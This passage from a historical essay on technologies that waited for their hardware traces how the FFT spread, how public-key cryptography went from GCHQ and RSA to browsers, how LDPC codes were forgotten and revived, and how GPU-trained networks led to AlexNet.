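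Several people in the early 1960s were using fast methods without publicizing them widely. Philip Rudnick, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, wrote that he had programmed the doubling method straight from Danielson and Lanczos. When Cooley asked why he hadn't published it, Rudnick said he had only wanted a program to analyze his data. Roger Hockney used a form of the FFT to solve an equation from physics before he saw any of the papers on it. Lloyd Welch, at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, derived an FFT at almost the same time as Cooley and Tukey, because a colleague needed one, and published it only in internal reports. The idea had been in print in English for more than twenty years, and someone with the right problem could find it or reinvent it, but no one had seen that almost everyone with a computer would want it.

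### How it spread

Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, served with Tukey on President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee in 1963. At a meeting, Garwin saw Tukey writing out sums of cosines and made notes on his method. Tukey had shown that if N is the product of two numbers a and b, the transform takes N(a + b) operations instead of N², and that repeating the trick reduces the count to a multiple of N log N.

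Accounts differ a little on why Garwin wanted the algorithm. Garwin (2006), in *Innovation for Fun and Profit*, a speech to a business audience, mentions a simulation of 20,000 nuclear spins in solid helium-3, whose pattern would have taken hours of costly computer time to work out. He brought the same problem to Cooley. Cooley later learned that Garwin cared far more about detecting Soviet nuclear tests from a distance, since the Soviet Union would not accept inspections and a test-ban treaty needed another means of verification. Rockmore says that Garwin used the helium problem to hide the national security purpose, though it may also have been a real problem he wanted to solve.

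Cooley didn't see why the calculation was important and gave it a little less priority than his own research. Garwin phoned him from time to time, and sometimes phoned his manager, until Cooley wrote the program. Garwin then told his many contacts about it, and requests for copies came in before there was a paper. A 1967 report from a seismic laboratory lists a private communication from Cooley dated 1964.

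IBM published the method partly for legal reasons. Frank Thomas, a patent attorney who attended the mathematics department's seminars, suggested that the method might be patentable. After Tukey pointed Cooley to Good's papers, IBM decided to put it in the public domain instead. Two colleagues designed a device that could carry out the computation, and Cooley mentioned the device in a footnote to the paper, which would keep anyone else from patenting the algorithm. Rockmore adds that IBM wasn't sure it could get a patent, because Tukey didn't work there, and that computer makers expected to make their money from hardware. A free algorithm that made it practical to analyze long records could persuade more organizations to buy big computers.

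The paper came out in *Mathematics of Computation* eight months after Cooley submitted it. IBM ran full-page advertisements in *Scientific American* and elsewhere describing one user's results. Even so, Schafer (2019) says in the memorial tribute *James W. Cooley* that the paper at first excited only a handful of pioneers already working on digital filters, and that Cooley hadn't even ordered reprints.

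Programs spread along with the paper. By February 1966, ten months after publication, a group at the Seismic Data Laboratory in Virginia, part of the company Teledyne, had its own FFT routine. In June 1967 an engineering journal on audio and electroacoustics devoted a special issue to the FFT. The next month *Three Fortran Programs That Perform the Cooley-Tukey Fourier Transform* (Brenner, 1967), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, provided complete listings in Fortran, the usual language for scientific work, so scientists could use the method without understanding it. Two years later IEEE Spectrum (1969), a general magazine for electrical engineers, ran a guided tour of the FFT.

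Engineers also organized a workshop on the FFT at Arden House, a mansion north of New York City. About a hundred people, including heart surgeons, geologists, statisticians and oceanographers, gave talks and worked on one another's problems. Cooley remembered workshops in 1967 and 1968, but the tribute published by the National Academies dates the first to October 6–8, 1968, and Oppenheim (2012), in *Algorithm Kings*, also puts it in 1968. Cooley's reference for the 1967 workshop is that year's special issue, so he may have conflated the two. If so, the method got its own conference after three and a half years, not two.

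Garwin's address at Arden House was about how hard all this had been. A journal index attaches an abstract to Cooley and Rader (1969), *The 1968 Arden house workshop on fast Fourier transform processing*, that evidently describes the address. In it Garwin, who had acted as "entrepreneur and missionary" for the FFT, concludes that publication alone doesn't bring a vastly better technique into wide use. The record mostly supports him. Publication in 1942 and 1958 had changed little, and the difference after 1963 was the telephone calls, the free programs and a large company's publicity.

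The FFT's replication lag, the time from the first public result to an independent group matching it, was close to zero, since Rudnick, Hockney and Welch had working versions of their own. Its adoption lag, the time until half of a method's potential users adopt it, is much harder to establish, because neither Cooley nor Rockmore counts users or citations for the first five years. The special issue, the Fortran listings and the range of people at Arden House suggest that signal processing specialists took up the FFT within about two years and other scientists within three or four.

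### What users gained

Lee Alsop, a geophysicist at IBM, tried the FFT on a seismograph record of an earthquake in Alaska's Rat Islands, which had 2,048 points covering 13½ hours. A conventional program took 1,567.8 seconds to compute the spectrum, and the FFT took 2.4. The FFT was about 650 times faster, although the expected speedup for 2,048 points, N/log₂ N, is only 186. The old program must also have been slow for some other reason, perhaps because it recomputed sines and cosines instead of looking them up in a table, so some of the gain came from better programming.

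The FFT was also more accurate. Computers round their results, so a method with fewer steps builds up less rounding error. Gordon Sande, a student of Tukey's, and Morven Gentleman found that the average error fell by about the same factor as the computing time.

Elsewhere the gains were much smaller. The Seismic Data Laboratory worked on detecting nuclear tests, the application Garwin had in mind. McCowan (1967), in *Finite Fourier Transform Theory and Its Application to the Computation of Convolutions*, says that the method can cut the time for a transform by "many tens of times" in some cases, but that the laboratory's programs for processing records from groups of seismometers ran only three or four times faster, and occasionally ten times.

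This is because these programs mostly did something other than compute a full transform. To find out whether two instruments recorded the same event, for example, an analyst slides one record along the other and calculates how well they match at each offset. Doing this directly takes roughly N operations per offset. The fast method is to transform both records, multiply the results point by point and transform back, three transforms in all. The analyst also has to pad the records with zeros, because the transform treats each record as if it repeated forever, and the end of one would otherwise overlap the beginning of the other.

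The analyst usually wants only a few hundred offsets, so the direct method never needed anything like N² operations. Cooley and colleagues worked out the ratio of operations for different cases. For records with a padded length of 16,384 points, it depends on the number of offsets as follows:

| Offsets wanted | Direct operations divided by FFT operations |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 1.5 |
| 128 | 3.0 |
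| 256 | 6.0 |
| 512 | 11.6 |
| 1,024 | 22.1 |
| 2,048 | 39.6 |

With 32 offsets, the FFT is slower. The laboratory's speedups of three to ten times are what one would expect with a little over a hundred to a few hundred offsets, although McCowan doesn't say how many it used. The ratio N/log₂ N for a record of this length is 1,170, which would have greatly overestimated the laboratory's gain.

Large speedups quoted later have a similar weakness. Garwin said that compressing a picture of a million pixels would have taken a trillion multiplications before the FFT and takes about 15 million with it, a saving he put at a factor of 100,000. But even without a fast algorithm, a program can transform a picture one row at a time and then one column at a time. For a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, this means 2,000 transforms of 1,000 points each, or two billion operations by the obvious method. The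 FFT needs about 20 million, so it saves a factor of about 100 over this sensible alternative.

### Data as the other ingredient

The FFT also had a complement, something else a method needs before it is useful. Most signals of interest, such as voices and vibrations, start as varying voltages. In the 1960s engineers developed analog-to-digital converters, which measure a voltage at regular intervals and pass the numbers to a computer. Rockmore gives their speed as 300,000 samples a second. At that rate, transforming one second of signal takes 90 billion operations by the obvious method and about 5.5 million by the FFT.

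Converters therefore created much of the need for the FFT. They also made digital processing possible, though not everyone thought it worthwhile. Oppenheim repeats a joke about the skeptics' view, in which digital signal processing lets an engineer replace a resistor and a capacitor with two filters, two converters and a general-purpose computer. Ordinary circuits could do simple filtering cheaply. Digital methods were more accurate and could do things that no physical circuit could, but without the FFT they were too slow for most purposes.

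The FFT spread faster in 1965 than the same idea had in 1942 or 1958, in large part because the two technologies arrived at about the same time. Cooley and colleagues expected the combination to last because the work in an FFT grows only slightly faster than the amount of data, so computers would keep up with measuring instruments if both improved at the same rate. With an N² method, instruments that produced ten times as much data would need a computer a hundred times as fast.

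The new method alone couldn't handle Connes's records, which had 512,000 points each and didn't fit in the fast memory of any existing computer. Cooley had standard ways to save work when a signal consists of real numbers rather than complex ones, and at Arden House he devised a version for her data, which were also symmetrical. Together these properties made three-quarters of the ordinary calculation redundant. Norman Brenner, then a graduate student, worked with her on a program that reordered the steps so that most of the data could stay in slower storage. Connes obtained the infrared spectra of the planets after what Cooley calls a monumental effort on her part, and the resulting atlas, published in 1969, became a standard reference.

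## Public-key cryptography: an algorithm that came before the machines

Public-key cryptography lets two strangers exchange secrets over a line that anyone can tap. It became public in 1976 and 1977, and most people first used it, usually without noticing, when they bought something through a web browser after 1995. The FFT ran well on machines that laboratories already owned, but for about ten years after 1977 ordinary computers were too slow to make much use of public-key cryptography.

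### Public and private keys

Older ciphers use the same key to scramble and unscramble a message, so two people have to share it secretly before they can communicate. Governments sent these keys by courier. Each pair of people also needs its own key, so a network of n members needs n(n − 1)/2 keys, which is 4,950 for a hundred members and nearly half a million for a thousand.

In a public-key system, each person has two keys, and each key decrypts what the other encrypts. Alice publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with her public key, but only she can decrypt it. If she encrypts something with her private key, anyone can use her public key to check that it came from her, so the encrypted text serves as a digital signature.

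In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, proposed the public-key cryptosystem without having a working example of one. They began by pointing out that cheap digital hardware had made good cryptographic devices cheaper. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found a system that worked, now known as RSA after their initials.

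Rivest (1985), in *RSA Chips (Past/Present/Future)*, gives a small example. Alice picks two prime numbers, 47 and 59, and multiplies them to get n = 2,773. She also needs two exponents whose product is one more than a multiple of 46 × 58, or 2,668. The numbers 17 and 157 will do, since 17 × 157 = 2,669. She publishes 17 and 2,773 and keeps 157 to herself. To send her the number 31, Bob raises it to the 17th power, divides by 2,773 and keeps the remainder:

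31^17 mod 2,773 = 587

Alice raises 587 to the 157th power in the same way and gets 31 back. This works because, by Euler's theorem, M^2,668 leaves a remainder of 1 for nearly every number M below 2,773, so M^2,669 leaves M.

An eavesdropper sees 2,773, 17 and 587. The obvious way to find 157 is to factor 2,773 into 47 and 59, then use those factors to calculate 2,668. Factoring 2,773 takes a moment, but in 1977 nobody could factor the product of two 100-digit primes.

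### Thirty seconds for one decryption

Alice's computer raises 587 to the 157th power with eleven multiplications instead of 156. It squares 587, squares the result, and so on up to the 128th power. Then it multiplies together the 1st, 4th, 8th, 16th and 128th powers, because those exponents add up to 157. After each multiplication, it divides by 2,773 and keeps the remainder.

With a 200-digit n, the private exponent is about 664 bits long, and the same procedure takes about a thousand multiplications of 200-digit numbers. A 32-bit processor cuts each number into 21 pieces and multiplies every piece of one by every piece of the other, which takes 441 small multiplications. Finding the remainder takes about as much work again. One decryption therefore takes nearly 900,000 small multiplications, plus the instructions for fetching, adding and storing the results. Rivest's Turing Award lecture,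 *The Early Days of RSA*, put the time at about 30 seconds on a VAX, a popular minicomputer that ran a million instructions a second. Doubling the number of digits multiplies the work by about eight.

Small computers were slower. In 1984 Rivest gave a time of two minutes for a microcomputer to process 200 digits, or about five bits a second. At that rate, a page of 2,000 characters would have taken about fifty minutes.

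The workaround was to use RSA only to send a key for an ordinary cipher, which then encrypted the message. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman suggested this in 1978 in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, but only in case their method turned out slower than DES, the new US standard cipher. They thought it might be faster on a general-purpose computer. Diffie (1988) recalls in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* that critics soon pointed out RSA ran about a thousand times slower than DES. For a long time he expected someone to find a public-key system fast enough to replace ordinary ciphers altogether, but nobody did.

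Diffie and Hellman's own method only lets two people agree on a key. Alice and Bob openly choose a number x and a large prime q. Alice picks a secret number a and sends Bob the remainder of x^a divided by q, and Bob does the same with a secret number b. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret and takes the remainder again. Both end up with the remainder of x^(ab), which they use as an ordinary key. An eavesdropper who saw both messages would have to recover a or b, and nobody knew a quick way to do that. The arithmetic is the same kind as RSA's and about as slow.

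Either way, the slow step happens only once, however long the conversation is. That made public-key cryptography far more practical, but a user still needed an affordable machine that could do the slow step in a reasonable time.

### The agency that had it first

The best evidence that the machines were the obstacle comes from Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, which had the method before anyone else. James Ellis, who worked there, knew that the armed forces had trouble supplying keys. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he traces his idea to a 1944 Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. A wiretapper would hear only noise, and the caller and receiver would need no shared secret.

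In January 1970 Ellis proved that the same thing was possible for written messages, using three giant look-up tables. The smallest had 2^100 entries (Cocks, 2008, *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*), far more than anyone could ever store. GCHQ's mathematicians and engineers spent the next few years looking for a calculation to replace the tables. Clifford Cocks heard about the problem in 1973, within six weeks of joining, and solved it at home that evening. His solution, described in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), was RSA with the public exponent set equal to n. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found the method that Diffie and Hellman would publish two years later.

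GCHQ now had two working methods and wanted to cut the large cost of distributing keys, but it built nothing. According to Cocks, the agency investigated how to implement the idea and preferred Williamson's version for engineering reasons, but it worried about how users would know whose key they had received and judged 1970s technology "not up to the job". In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says the agency was right, because the method would have needed special hardware and still been very slow, and the whole purpose was to save money. Cocks was a participant recalling events decades later, but the speeds that Rivest gives for the same period support his account.

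### From special chips to the browser

The first serious customer in the United States was Sandia National Laboratories, which handled the mathematics of nuclear command and control. Sandia wanted seismometers on Soviet soil to sign their readings, so that the host country could read the data but not alter it. The FFT had helped make such monitoring practical, and RSA could make it trustworthy. Sandia announced an RSA circuit board in 1979, and MIT built one at about the same time.

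Engineers then spent a decade making the arithmetic faster. Nechvatal (1991), in *Public-Key Cryptography*, a survey for the US standards agency, gives speeds for the end of that period. Here are the times for one operation, converted from bits per second where necessary:

| Hardware | Digits in n | Time in seconds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT board, about 1979 | 100 | 0.05 | Diffie |
| MIT chip, 1980 (design speed) | 154 | 0.4 | Rivest |
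| Sandia pair of chips, 1982 | 101 | 0.8 | Rivest |
| Microcomputer software, 1984 | 200 | 120 | Rivest |
| Software, about 1990 | 154 | 0.05 | Nechvatal |
| Special hardware, about 1990 | 153 | 0.002 | Nechvatal |

The MIT board cost $3,000. The MIT chip never worked reliably, so the 0.4 seconds in Rivest's lecture is probably the time it was designed to achieve. The software of about 1990 ran on a signal-processing chip, which was better at multiplication than the desktop processors of the time. Cylink, a California company, brought out commercial RSA chips in the mid-1980s.

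Public-key cryptography was first used on a large scale in secure telephones. By 1983 the US National Security Agency (NSA) had fewer than ten thousand of its latest secure phones, which cost $12,000 or more each, and callers often got a busy signal from the center that issued their keys. The NSA's next model, the STU-III, used public keys, cost about $3,000 and took about fifteen seconds to set up a secure call. Deliveries began in November 1987, ten years after RSA. A VAX minicomputer, at 30 seconds per decryption, could also have set up a call in a tolerable time, but putting one on every desk was impractical.

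A web server has more work to do than a telephone because it must do the slow step for every visitor. At 30 seconds each, a VAX could have handled 2,880 visitors a day. A 1994 desktop processor ran about 70 million instructions a second, so the same program would have taken about 0.4 seconds, the design speed of the MIT chip, and the processor could have handled about 200,000 visitors a day. Rivest said in 2003 that software had become 2,000 times faster, which would cut the time to 15 milliseconds and allow nearly six million visitors a day.

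Netscape put Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) into its browser in March 1995, mainly so that people could safely send credit card numbers to shops. SSL uses public keys to agree on a shared secret key, which encrypts the rest of the session. In *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, van Oorschot sees little effect of public-key cryptography on society before 1995, and counts SSL and its successor, TLS, as the main technologies behind online shopping.

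### Which causes mattered

Slow machines explain most of the delay up to the late 1980s, but not the delay from about 1990 to 1995, when a cheap chip could do the arithmetic in a twentieth of a second. Lotus Notes, an office program, had included RSA since 1989, and a free email encryption program called PGP followed in 1991. But few people had a reason to send secrets to strangers by computer until they could shop on the web.

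Secrecy delayed the practical use of public-key cryptography very little. GCHQ had the RSA method in 1973, four years before the public did, but couldn't afford to use it. American officials later tried to slow the technology's spread. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an NSA history article by Bomgardner, quotes an agency mathematician who worried in 1979 that public-key products would make foreign messages harder to read. In 1991 the US government proposed a standard for digital signatures that, unlike RSA, couldn't also encrypt. Van Oorschot attributes this to the NSA, which didn't want a signature standard that would spread RSA encryption.

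Export rules had a similar purpose. Until 2000 the US generally let companies ship browsers abroad only with short keys for the ordinary cipher, at first 40 bits. Foreign users could still use SSL, but with weak encryption.

MIT held the US patent on RSA from September 1983 and licensed it exclusively to the inventors' company. Pinsent Masons' *Encryption patent is released two weeks early* reported that around 90 per cent of products sold with encryption used RSA, including the Netscape and Microsoft browsers. The company gave up its rights on September 6, 2000, two weeks before the patent expired. IT World Canada's *RSA encryption patent released* reported that analysts expected more secure programs from small firms that couldn't afford a license. The patent probably held such firms back, but it can't have mattered much to web users, whose browsers were already licensed.

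Another cause is specific to cryptography. Nobody can prove that RSA is secure, so people could come to trust it only through years of failed attacks. Banks in particular were still hesitant in the early 1990s.

After 2000, computers were fast enough, the patent had expired and many shops sold on the web, yet most web pages were still sent unencrypted. To encrypt a site, its owner needed a certificate, a signed statement from a trusted company that a public key really belongs to that site. Kohnfelder, an MIT undergraduate, had proposed certificates in *Towards a Practical Public-key Cryptosystem* (1978). They cost money and were troublesome to set up until a project called Let's Encrypt began issuing them free, with software to install them. Encrypted pages passed half of those loaded in the Firefox browser in early 2017, about 22 years after SSL and 40 after RSA. By early 2020 the share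 was over 90 per cent for Firefox users in the United States.

End-to-end encryption never became common for email, because no single organization could vouch for everyone's keys. WhatsApp, which could vouch for the keys of all its users, turned it on for over a billion people in April 2016.

### The idle machines that broke codes

The overhang in this field mostly helped people who wanted to break ciphers. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a public-key system that would have suited the computers of the day. It was based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Encrypting a message took about 200 additions, while RSA needed hundreds of multiplications, and Nechvatal thought knapsack systems might rival DES in speed.

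In March 1982 Shamir announced an attack on the basic version, using new mathematics from Amsterdam, and others soon extended it. At a conference that summer Adleman broke a challenge message live on an Apple II, a home computer. Two years later Ernie Brickell used a Cray supercomputer to break a version disguised forty times over, which took about an hour. Desktop computers able to break the basic system were in use before the system was invented, and confidence in it collapsed within months after the attack was announced.

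RSA held up better, though attackers benefited considerably from machines bought for other purposes. In 1977 its inventors offered $100 to anyone who could read a message encrypted with a 129-digit n, and estimated that factoring n would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1984 Rivest estimated 103 years for 125 digits with the technology of the time. In 1994 volunteers factored the 129-digit number with thousands of computers connected by the Internet. They used the quadratic sieve, an algorithm that is easy to divide among many machines. The volunteers' computers were convertible capacity, and the sieve and the network made it usable. RSA's users could respond by choosing a longer n, although this made decryption slower.

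### Replacing RSA when machines were ample

The later history of public keys shows how long a change can take even when nobody is waiting for hardware. In 1985 Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed doing Diffie and Hellman's exchange with points on an elliptic curve instead of ordinary numbers. This gives the same security with much shorter keys and less arithmetic. Even so, RSA remained the usual way to agree on keys on the web until the second half of 2013, when the use of elliptic curves rose sharply to about 90 per cent of connections. Van Oorschot links the switch to Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance that June. With elliptic curves and temporary keys, someone who steals a site's long-term key still can't read traffic they recorded earlier.

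In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would break both RSA and elliptic curves on a large quantum computer, which nobody is known to have built. Spies can record messages now and decrypt them if such a machine appears, so governments wanted replacements early. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three in August 2024. The one for agreeing on keys takes about as much processor time as elliptic curves or less, but each side sends about 1,100 bytes instead of 32.

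Google had turned on a draft version in its Chrome browser a few months before the standard was final. By late October 2025, Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of websites, was using post-quantum key agreement for more than half of its human visitors. Adoption reached this level little more than a year after the standard because a few companies write the browsers and run many of the servers, and both update automatically.

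Signatures are moving much more slowly. The new ones take about 2,400 bytes or more, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve signature, and replacing them means changing certificates, bank hardware and devices that may never get an update. In November 2024 NIST proposed phasing out RSA and elliptic curves at common sizes after 2030 and banning them in federal systems after 2035.

In September 2022, the NSA had set its own timetable for the most sensitive US networks, with deadlines between 2030 and 2033 for most equipment to use only the new algorithms. Both timetables allowed years for the change, although existing machines could run the new algorithms.

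### Error-correcting codes that waited thirty years

Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes are a second method that arrived early. An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage from noise. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that for any noisy channel there is a maximum rate at which messages can get through almost without error, but he didn't give a practical way to reach it. Robert Gallager came close to that rate with LDPC codes in his doctoral work at MIT in 1960, which he published in 1962 and 1963.

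In Gallager's codes, each extra bit checks only a few of the others. The receiver starts with a guess about every bit and an estimate of how likely that guess is to be right. Each check then revises the guess for each bit it covers, using the other bits it covers, and the process repeats until every check is satisfied. The codes work best with long blocks, which take a lot of computation to decode. A block of 10,000 bits with three checks on each bit has 30,000 links between bits and checks. Sending revised guesses both ways along every link for fifty rounds takes three million updates. At several instructions per update, a machine running a million instructions a second would need ten seconds or more to decode one second of a 10,000-bit-per-second signal. Computers of the early 1960s were slower than that.

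Engineers mostly forgot Gallager's codes. In 1993 a French group announced turbo codes, which came surprisingly close to Shannon's limit by a similar process of repeated guessing. In the mid-1990s David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered Gallager's codes and showed that they did about as well. A satellite television standard from the early 2000s uses them, and so do 5G phones for data.

For perhaps the first twenty of those thirty years, the codes were like RSA in 1977, a good method without an affordable machine to run it. Special chips could probably have decoded them by the late 1980s, so the last few years look more like a real overhang, in which the hardware was good enough and the method was published but unused.

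## Deep learning on graphics chips: hardware built for games

A neural network is a program controlled by a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Deep learning uses networks with several layers of weights. Researchers had published its main ideas by 1989, but most machine vision researchers paid little attention until 2012, when a network trained on two gaming graphics cards won the field's leading contest by a wide margin. Deep learning is a clear case of convertible capacity. It became practical largely because researchers learned to use graphics chips, which millions of people had already bought to play games, whereas RSA became practical because ordinary chips got faster.

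### Why the arithmetic suits a graphics chip

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs needs a million multiplications for one image. For 1,000 images, the work amounts to multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, which takes a billion multiplications. The result is a million sums, none of which depends on any other, so a machine with enough processors could calculate them all at once.

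Drawing a scene in a game is a similar job. The chip runs the same short program for every pixel, and no pixel's color depends on another's. The GeForce GTX 280, a games card that Nvidia sold from 2008, had 240 small processors for this. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) explains that a GPU uses most of its transistors for arithmetic, while an ordinary processor uses many of them to store recent data and manage the order of its work.

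The weakness of this design is that copying data to and from the card is slow. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on a GTX 280, the job took about 20 milliseconds. Arithmetic took only 0.5 per cent of that time, and copying numbers between the computer's main memory and the card took the rest. A GPU is therefore much more useful if the weights stay on the card throughout training.

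Networks for images also rely on convolution. The program slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so the same weights can detect an edge wherever it appears. A 5-by-5 grid fits into a 28-by-28 image in 576 positions, which takes 25 weights and 14,400 multiplications. Giving each of 576 units its own weight for every pixel would take 451,584 weights and as many multiplications. Large networks still need a great deal of arithmetic because they use hundreds of these grids in each layer.

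To train a network, the program compares its output with the right answer and expresses the error as one number, the loss. Backpropagation then works from the last layer back to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find how fast the loss would change if each weight changed. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if a weight is 0.5, the loss rises at a rate of 2 as that weight increases, and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, note that the backward calculation closely resembles the forward one, so hardware that speeds up one can speed up both. But training needs more precise numbers than running a trained network does. It also needs more memory, because the program must keep each layer's output for the backward pass.

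### Networks disguised as drawings

Engineers had tried building special chips for neural networks since the 1980s. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes several that didn't last, because custom chips were expensive to revise and had no consumer market to fund the work. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) reported that such hardware usually "ends up in disaster", being costly, badly documented and obsolete within a few years. Graphics cards avoided these problems. A high-end one cost $200 to $500, and sales to gamers paid for frequent new generations.

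Graphics chips were hard to use for other work because programmers had to present every calculation as a drawing. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, stored their two matrices as textures, the images that games wrap around objects. They then had the card, an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, draw one rectangle covering the screen and compute each pixel as the sum of products of a row from one texture and a column from the other. The network, which detected text in images, ran about 20 times faster than on an ordinary processor.

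Preparing the textures took 88 per cent of the card's time. The multiplication and the function applied afterwards took so little time that the speed-up would have been about 190-fold without the preparation. Oh and Jung used the card only to run a network, not to train it.

Steinkraus and colleagues did train a neural network, on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 scanned handwritten digits. They needed about twenty separate drawing programs. On an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra, their largest network trained 3.3 times as fast as with a basic program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But Intel's library of fast mathematical routines made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as the Pentium running a well-written program.

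Training on an ATI card was seven times as fast as with the basic program, but the resulting network made about twice as many errors. Training makes huge numbers of tiny changes to the weights, and the card lost any change smaller than roughly 1/100,000 of a weight's value because it stored numbers in 24 bits, with 16 for the significant digits.

In 2005 people owned many graphics cards but couldn't get much out of them for deep learning, so dating the overhang from the first programmable cards would overstate its length.

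In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language much like C that let people write ordinary programs for its cards. Ian Buck, who had worked on the 2005 experiments, had moved to Nvidia and led the project. According to the abstract of *Neural Network Implementation using CUDA and OpenMP* (2008), from Jung's group, CUDA appealed to programmers because they no longer had to master graphics languages that assumed a knowledge of computer graphics.

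### Speed-ups of forty and seventy

Two years after CUDA, Raina and colleagues used a GTX 280 graphics card to train deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabeled examples. The card was 12 to 72 times as fast as a carefully tuned program on a dual-core processor, with the largest gains on the largest networks. Training a network with 45 million weights on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of more than a day. They could train a network with 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks. The networks they found in earlier papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. For a design with many small matrices, the card was only about ten times as fast.

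The graphics cards' advantage over a tuned program had grown from about 1.5 times to as much as 72 times in four years. Both the cards and the programming language had become much better, but it is hard to say how much each contributed because the new language, CUDA, doesn't work on cards as old as the GeForce 6800.

A group at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, then used the extra speed to train a large network with an old method. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used plain backpropagation, with no convolution, on a network with 12 million weights. They slightly deformed the MNIST digits before every pass so that there were always new examples to train on. The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35 per cent. The best earlier result, from a more complicated method, was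 0.39 per cent.

Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280, which performed the main steps 40 times as fast as the computer's ordinary processor. Training on that processor would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processor cores were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried networks of this kind on MNIST, more than a decade earlier. The same training would have taken about ten years on one of those cores. The team concluded that hardware progress may matter more than progress in algorithms.

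Early in 2011 the group published records for convolutional networks on two harder sets of pictures. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained large networks in "days instead of months" on GTX 480 and GTX 580 cards. Their program ran two to three times as fast on a GTX 480 as on the previous generation's GTX 285. The error rate was 2.53 per cent on NORB, a set of photographs of toys, where the best earlier rate was 2.87, and 19.51 per cent on CIFAR10, a set of tiny color photographs. One NORB network took under three hours to train, so the group could train it 100 times to see how much the results varied.

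Later that year the group entered a contest on recognizing traffic signs, with several networks voting on each picture. Its error rate was 0.56 per cent, compared with 1.19 per cent for people, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the group's leaders. The best entry that didn't use a neural network made six times as many errors as the group's. In February 2012 the group's *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* reported that similar combinations of networks had reached an error rate of about 0.2 per cent on MNIST, roughly human level, after the record had stayed near 0.4 per cent for almost a decade.

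### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which online workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 its makers held a yearly contest using about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. A program could give five labels for each test photograph and made an error if none was right.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered the 2012 ImageNet contest with the network now known as AlexNet. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. They split it between two GTX 580 cards, with three gigabytes of memory each, because it didn't fit on one. Training took five to six days. The Lugano group had found a processor forty times slower than a card on its digit network. At that ratio, training AlexNet on a processor would have taken more than a year.

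AlexNet also relied on some newer techniques. Its units replaced negative sums with zero, which made training several times faster than with the curved functions that most networks used. The program cropped and mirrored the photographs to produce more examples. During training, it also switched off a random half of the units in two of the large layers, a technique called dropout, to keep the network from memorizing the examples, which a network with fifty weights for every photograph can easily do. A single network's error rate was about 18 per cent, and averaging the predictions of five networks lowered it to 16.4.

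Every other team in 2012 had an error rate above 26 per cent. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organizers, gives the best score for every team, and these are the top two in each year:

| Year | Winner | Winner's error (%) | Next team's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2 | 33.6 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8 | 31.0 |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4 | 26.2 |
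| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7 | 7.3 |

The best of the older methods did slightly worse in 2012 than the winner had done in 2011, so progress with those methods seems to have been stalling. But the contest makes deep learning's progress look more sudden than it was. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011. Networks trained on GPUs were already beating other methods at recognizing digits and traffic signs in those years, and if one had been entered in 2011, it might have had an error rate between 25.8% and 16.4%.

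### What was missing before 2012

Sze and colleagues give three reasons for deep learning's success in the early 2010s: more data, more computing power and better techniques. Programming tools were also needed. Because all four had to be available at once, the graphics cards can be counted as idle only from the date the last one arrived.

If a 2009 card ran a convolutional network two to three times more slowly than a GTX 480, two such cards would have needed perhaps two or three weeks to train AlexNet. But a GTX 280 had only one gigabyte of memory, so a team would have needed about six of them or a smaller network. A determined laboratory could probably have afforded that in 2009, two years after CUDA's release.

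The labeled photographs arrived at nearly the same time, with ImageNet released in 2009 and the contest's 1.2 million images in 2010. AlexNet's hardware overhang was therefore about two or three years, much shorter than the roughly twelve years in which computers could have run the FFT.

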